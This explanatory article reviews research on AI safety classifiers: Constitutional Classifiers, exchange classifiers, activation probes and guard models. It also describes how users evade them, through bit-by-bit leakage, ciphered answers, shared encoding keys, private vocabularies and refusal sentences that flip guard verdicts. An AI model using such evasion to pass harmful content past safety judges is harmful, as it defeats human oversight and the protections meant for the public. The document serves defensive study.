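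Even a filter that permits only two answers can leak a forbidden one. The user lets one permitted answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the forbidden answer one bit at a time in separate conversations. At 8 bits per character, the 11-character answer "six minutes" would take 88 conversations.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats every possible disguise as a real one, so it rules out a guarantee but not a useful filter. A probabilistic filter could allow "cat" because such swaps are rare, and it would usually be right.

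It also assumes that the model can carry out the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models often make mistakes, although tools such as code interpreters help. Disguising an answer can also make it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two techniques that split up the request and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one technique and to 32.3 percent with the other. The difference suggests a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

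The user also needs a suitable transformation. Swapping "six" and "cat" works only if the user already has a list of possible answers. A user who doesn't know what the harmful answer will say needs a general method such as encryption, but ordinary encrypted text looks like gibberish, which a filter can detect.

The user and the model must share the key to the encoding, and users often state it in the conversation, where a judge can read it too. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their impossibility theorem does not cover a filter that checks the request and the answer together.

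They also describe a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret key while others read their messages. Each party picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own number with the value it received, and both get the same key. An eavesdropper who has only the two values cannot feasibly compute the key. But a language model would probably have to write out the calculation or run it with a tool, and the company that operates the model can inspect both. A key planted in the model's training data would be harder to find. Ball's group proved that a judge may also lack the time to compute a key from information it does have.

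### Blocking coded communication as such

A judge can notice that two parties are setting up a code even if it can't break the code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built on this idea. The system starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what is permitted and restricted. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and common medications, and restricted content includes ways to obtain controlled chemicals.

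A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. The developers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known techniques for getting past safeguards. They use the results, along with a pool of harmless material, to train two classifiers:

- **The input classifier** reads the request. It also learns to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise the answer so that it makes sense only alongside the request.
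- **The output classifier** reads only the answer and updates its score at every token. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Early in training, the developers compare its score at each token, sₜ, with the correct verdict on the whole answer. They gradually replace that score with the highest one so far:

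pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5, the system stops at the second token, so the low third score has no effect. Training on the running maximum, which is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, prepares the classifier for stopping early.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Some of the best-scoring reports earned their points mainly by exploiting the grading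 with long answers.

However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's consumer site, so it was too strict to use. The input classifier also contributed more to its success than the output classifier did. On a sample of prompts from the contest, attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2 percent with the input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers.

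A second version used a smaller model for the classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. The researchers tested it on 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text transformations left out of its training. It refused more than 95 percent of them, while the model without classifiers refused 14 percent. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computing power.

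This is close to a test on unseen forms, but it included no harmless requests in the same disguises, so the classifiers may have detected the disguises instead of the harm.

### From two judgments to one

Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in this design. The input classifier might miss a request whose pieces are scattered through harmless-looking text. A user could also give the model a private vocabulary, such as "lamps" for eggs and "the library" for boiling water. The model would then answer, "Leave the lamps in the library for six minutes." Neither classifier can decode this answer, because the input classifier receives only the prompt, where the vocabulary is defined, and the output classifier receives only the answer.

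An exchange classifier reads both the request and the answer. The researchers didn't have to train one specially, because their existing input classifier also worked well when given the answer along with the request. This took more compute, since a larger model now had to read every answer. They reduced the compute by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10 percent of it to a larger one. In the final version, a probe on the main model's activations does the screening and passes on about 5.5 percent, and the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's.

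In the table, a weakness is serious if one attack got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative cost of safeguards | Test queries | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
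| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first row is for a later version of the 2025 design with different thresholds, so its refusal rate can't be compared with the earlier 0.38 points.

The exchange classifier's weakness rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the separate classifiers' rate, testers would find about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence that judging the request and answer together helps.

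The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1 percent extra computation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system without finding one method that got it to answer all eight questions.

The refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000, is weak evidence of how the system treats people who use ciphers for harmless purposes. A classifier trained to block coded communication might block all of their ciphered requests. If one harmless request in 10,000 were in cipher, this would add only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate.

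Other developers also judge requests and answers together. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) is a guard model with 4 billion parameters that reads the user's prompt, any image and the answer in a single context. Nvidia trained it in 12 languages because moderation centered on English leaves gaps in other languages.

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported an automated technique that still got past the best-defended systems. But such attacks can be expensive. In July, FAR.AI compared four leading models and found no general method of getting past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

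### When refusal wording hides a harmful answer

An output judge can fail even when the answer is in plain English. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a standard refusal sentence to harmful answers without changing the harmful content, and tested nine guard models from six families. As a control, they added other sentences, such as a statement about the capital of France.

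The table covers the five guards whose training data is public. Each percentage is a share of all the harmful answers in the test. A verdict counts as flipped if any of three added sentences changed it from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Harmful answers caught, unaltered | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
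| GuardReasoner (1B) | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard flagged about two-thirds of the harmful answers, but adding a refusal to them reversed more than half of those correct verdicts. Refusals also reversed verdicts when they came in the middle or at the end of the answer. Fuller refusals had more effect than fragments.

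The training data probably explains this. WildGuard's data includes 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled harmless. In GuardReasoner's data, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard trained on such examples can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, because the examples include almost no answers that refuse and then help anyway. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data with more varied safe answers, including some that explain a danger or suggest an alternative. Refusal sentences affected them little more than the control sentences did.

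The shortcut also casts doubt on some research results. Besides judging harm, WildGuard labels answers as refusals or compliance, and the added sentences changed that label from compliance to refusal for 51.5 percent of the harmful answers. Two of the foreign-language studies, by Ifebi's and Wang's groups, used WildGuard as their judge. If a model apologized and then gave harmful help, those groups may have counted the reply as a refusal.

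Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the guards by switching off the internal components most responsible for the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers with flipped verdicts fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, and accuracy on unaltered answers changed little. The guards could still recognize genuine refusals, so they do not need the shortcut to do so.

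### Reading the model's activations

A guard can also read the main model's activations. This is attractive for re-expressed requests because the guard doesn't have to learn every cipher or language itself. If the main model has understood a request, its activations should contain some trace of the meaning.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, applied this idea to 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers. They looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 70B where a sentence and its translation had the most similar activations, compared with unrelated sentences:

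U = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

If translated pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and unrelated pairs 0.3, the layer scores 0.5. A high score means the layer's activations depend more on meaning than on language. The researchers then trained a small classifier on activations from the highest-scoring layer, using examples in half the languages and ciphers.

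The classifier averaged 86.2 percent accuracy in natural languages and 73.1 percent in ciphers. The ciphers also had much lower U scores, which suggests that the model often failed to recover their meaning. A guard that reads activations can't detect a meaning the model hasn't computed, but a model that can't interpret a request is also less likely to give useful help with it.

Several of the test sets, including HarmBench and MultiJail, contain only harmful requests, so these accuracy figures do not show how well the classifier separates harm from form.

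Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested an activation guard on the case in Glukhov's theorem, where the model disguises its answer. Their model played an assistant that had access to a patient's records but could discuss only the patient's policy and current conditions with an insurance agent. The guard was a probe trained on proper and improper requests. The researchers then told the assistant to shift every letter of its answer three places along the alphabet. A filter that cannot undo the shift could not judge such an answer. The probe still identified improper requests with high accuracy in all but the earliest layers, though by smaller margins.

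The probe succeeded because it judged the request, which was still in plain English, before the model wrote anything. The result shows that disguising the answer doesn't hide the purpose of a readable request, but it provides no evidence about requests that are themselves in cipher.

The reported accuracy may also be too high. The 16,000 examples combine only about 80 prompts with 200 patient profiles, and the researchers only made sure that no prompt-profile pair appeared in both training and testing. A probe could have been tested on a prompt that was also in its training data, paired with a different patient. A similar flaw led Zhang's group to withdraw its probe result.

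An activation guard can also monitor the answer as the model writes it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The guard updates a running summary of the conversation at each token, so its score reflects earlier messages too. The researchers trained it on more than a million separately labeled passages from conversations with agents, so it can flag a harmful request, clear the flag when the model refuses, and flag the conversation again if the model later helps.

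The guard caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a separate language model that read the text. The researchers had set the guard's threshold to flag no more than 5 percent of a set of difficult harmless conversations. With an extra processor for the guard, the system produced text only 0.6 percent more slowly. However, the study measured ordinary cyber misuse, so the guard still needs to be tested on requests and answers translated into another form.

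Activation guards can fail on unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar kinds of harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers. A probe trained on general harm never exceeded 65 percent accuracy on Das and Fioretto's privacy task, so a company may need a separate probe for each kind of harm.

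These guards also need access to the model's internals while it runs. The company that operates a model has that access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. A business that uses a model through a programming interface usually receives only text, so it can add a text guard but not a probe. Probes are also specific to the model whose activations they were trained on. When Das and Fioretto applied theirs to a fine-tuned version of the same model, accuracy fell in most layers, and they recommend retraining the probe after every such update.
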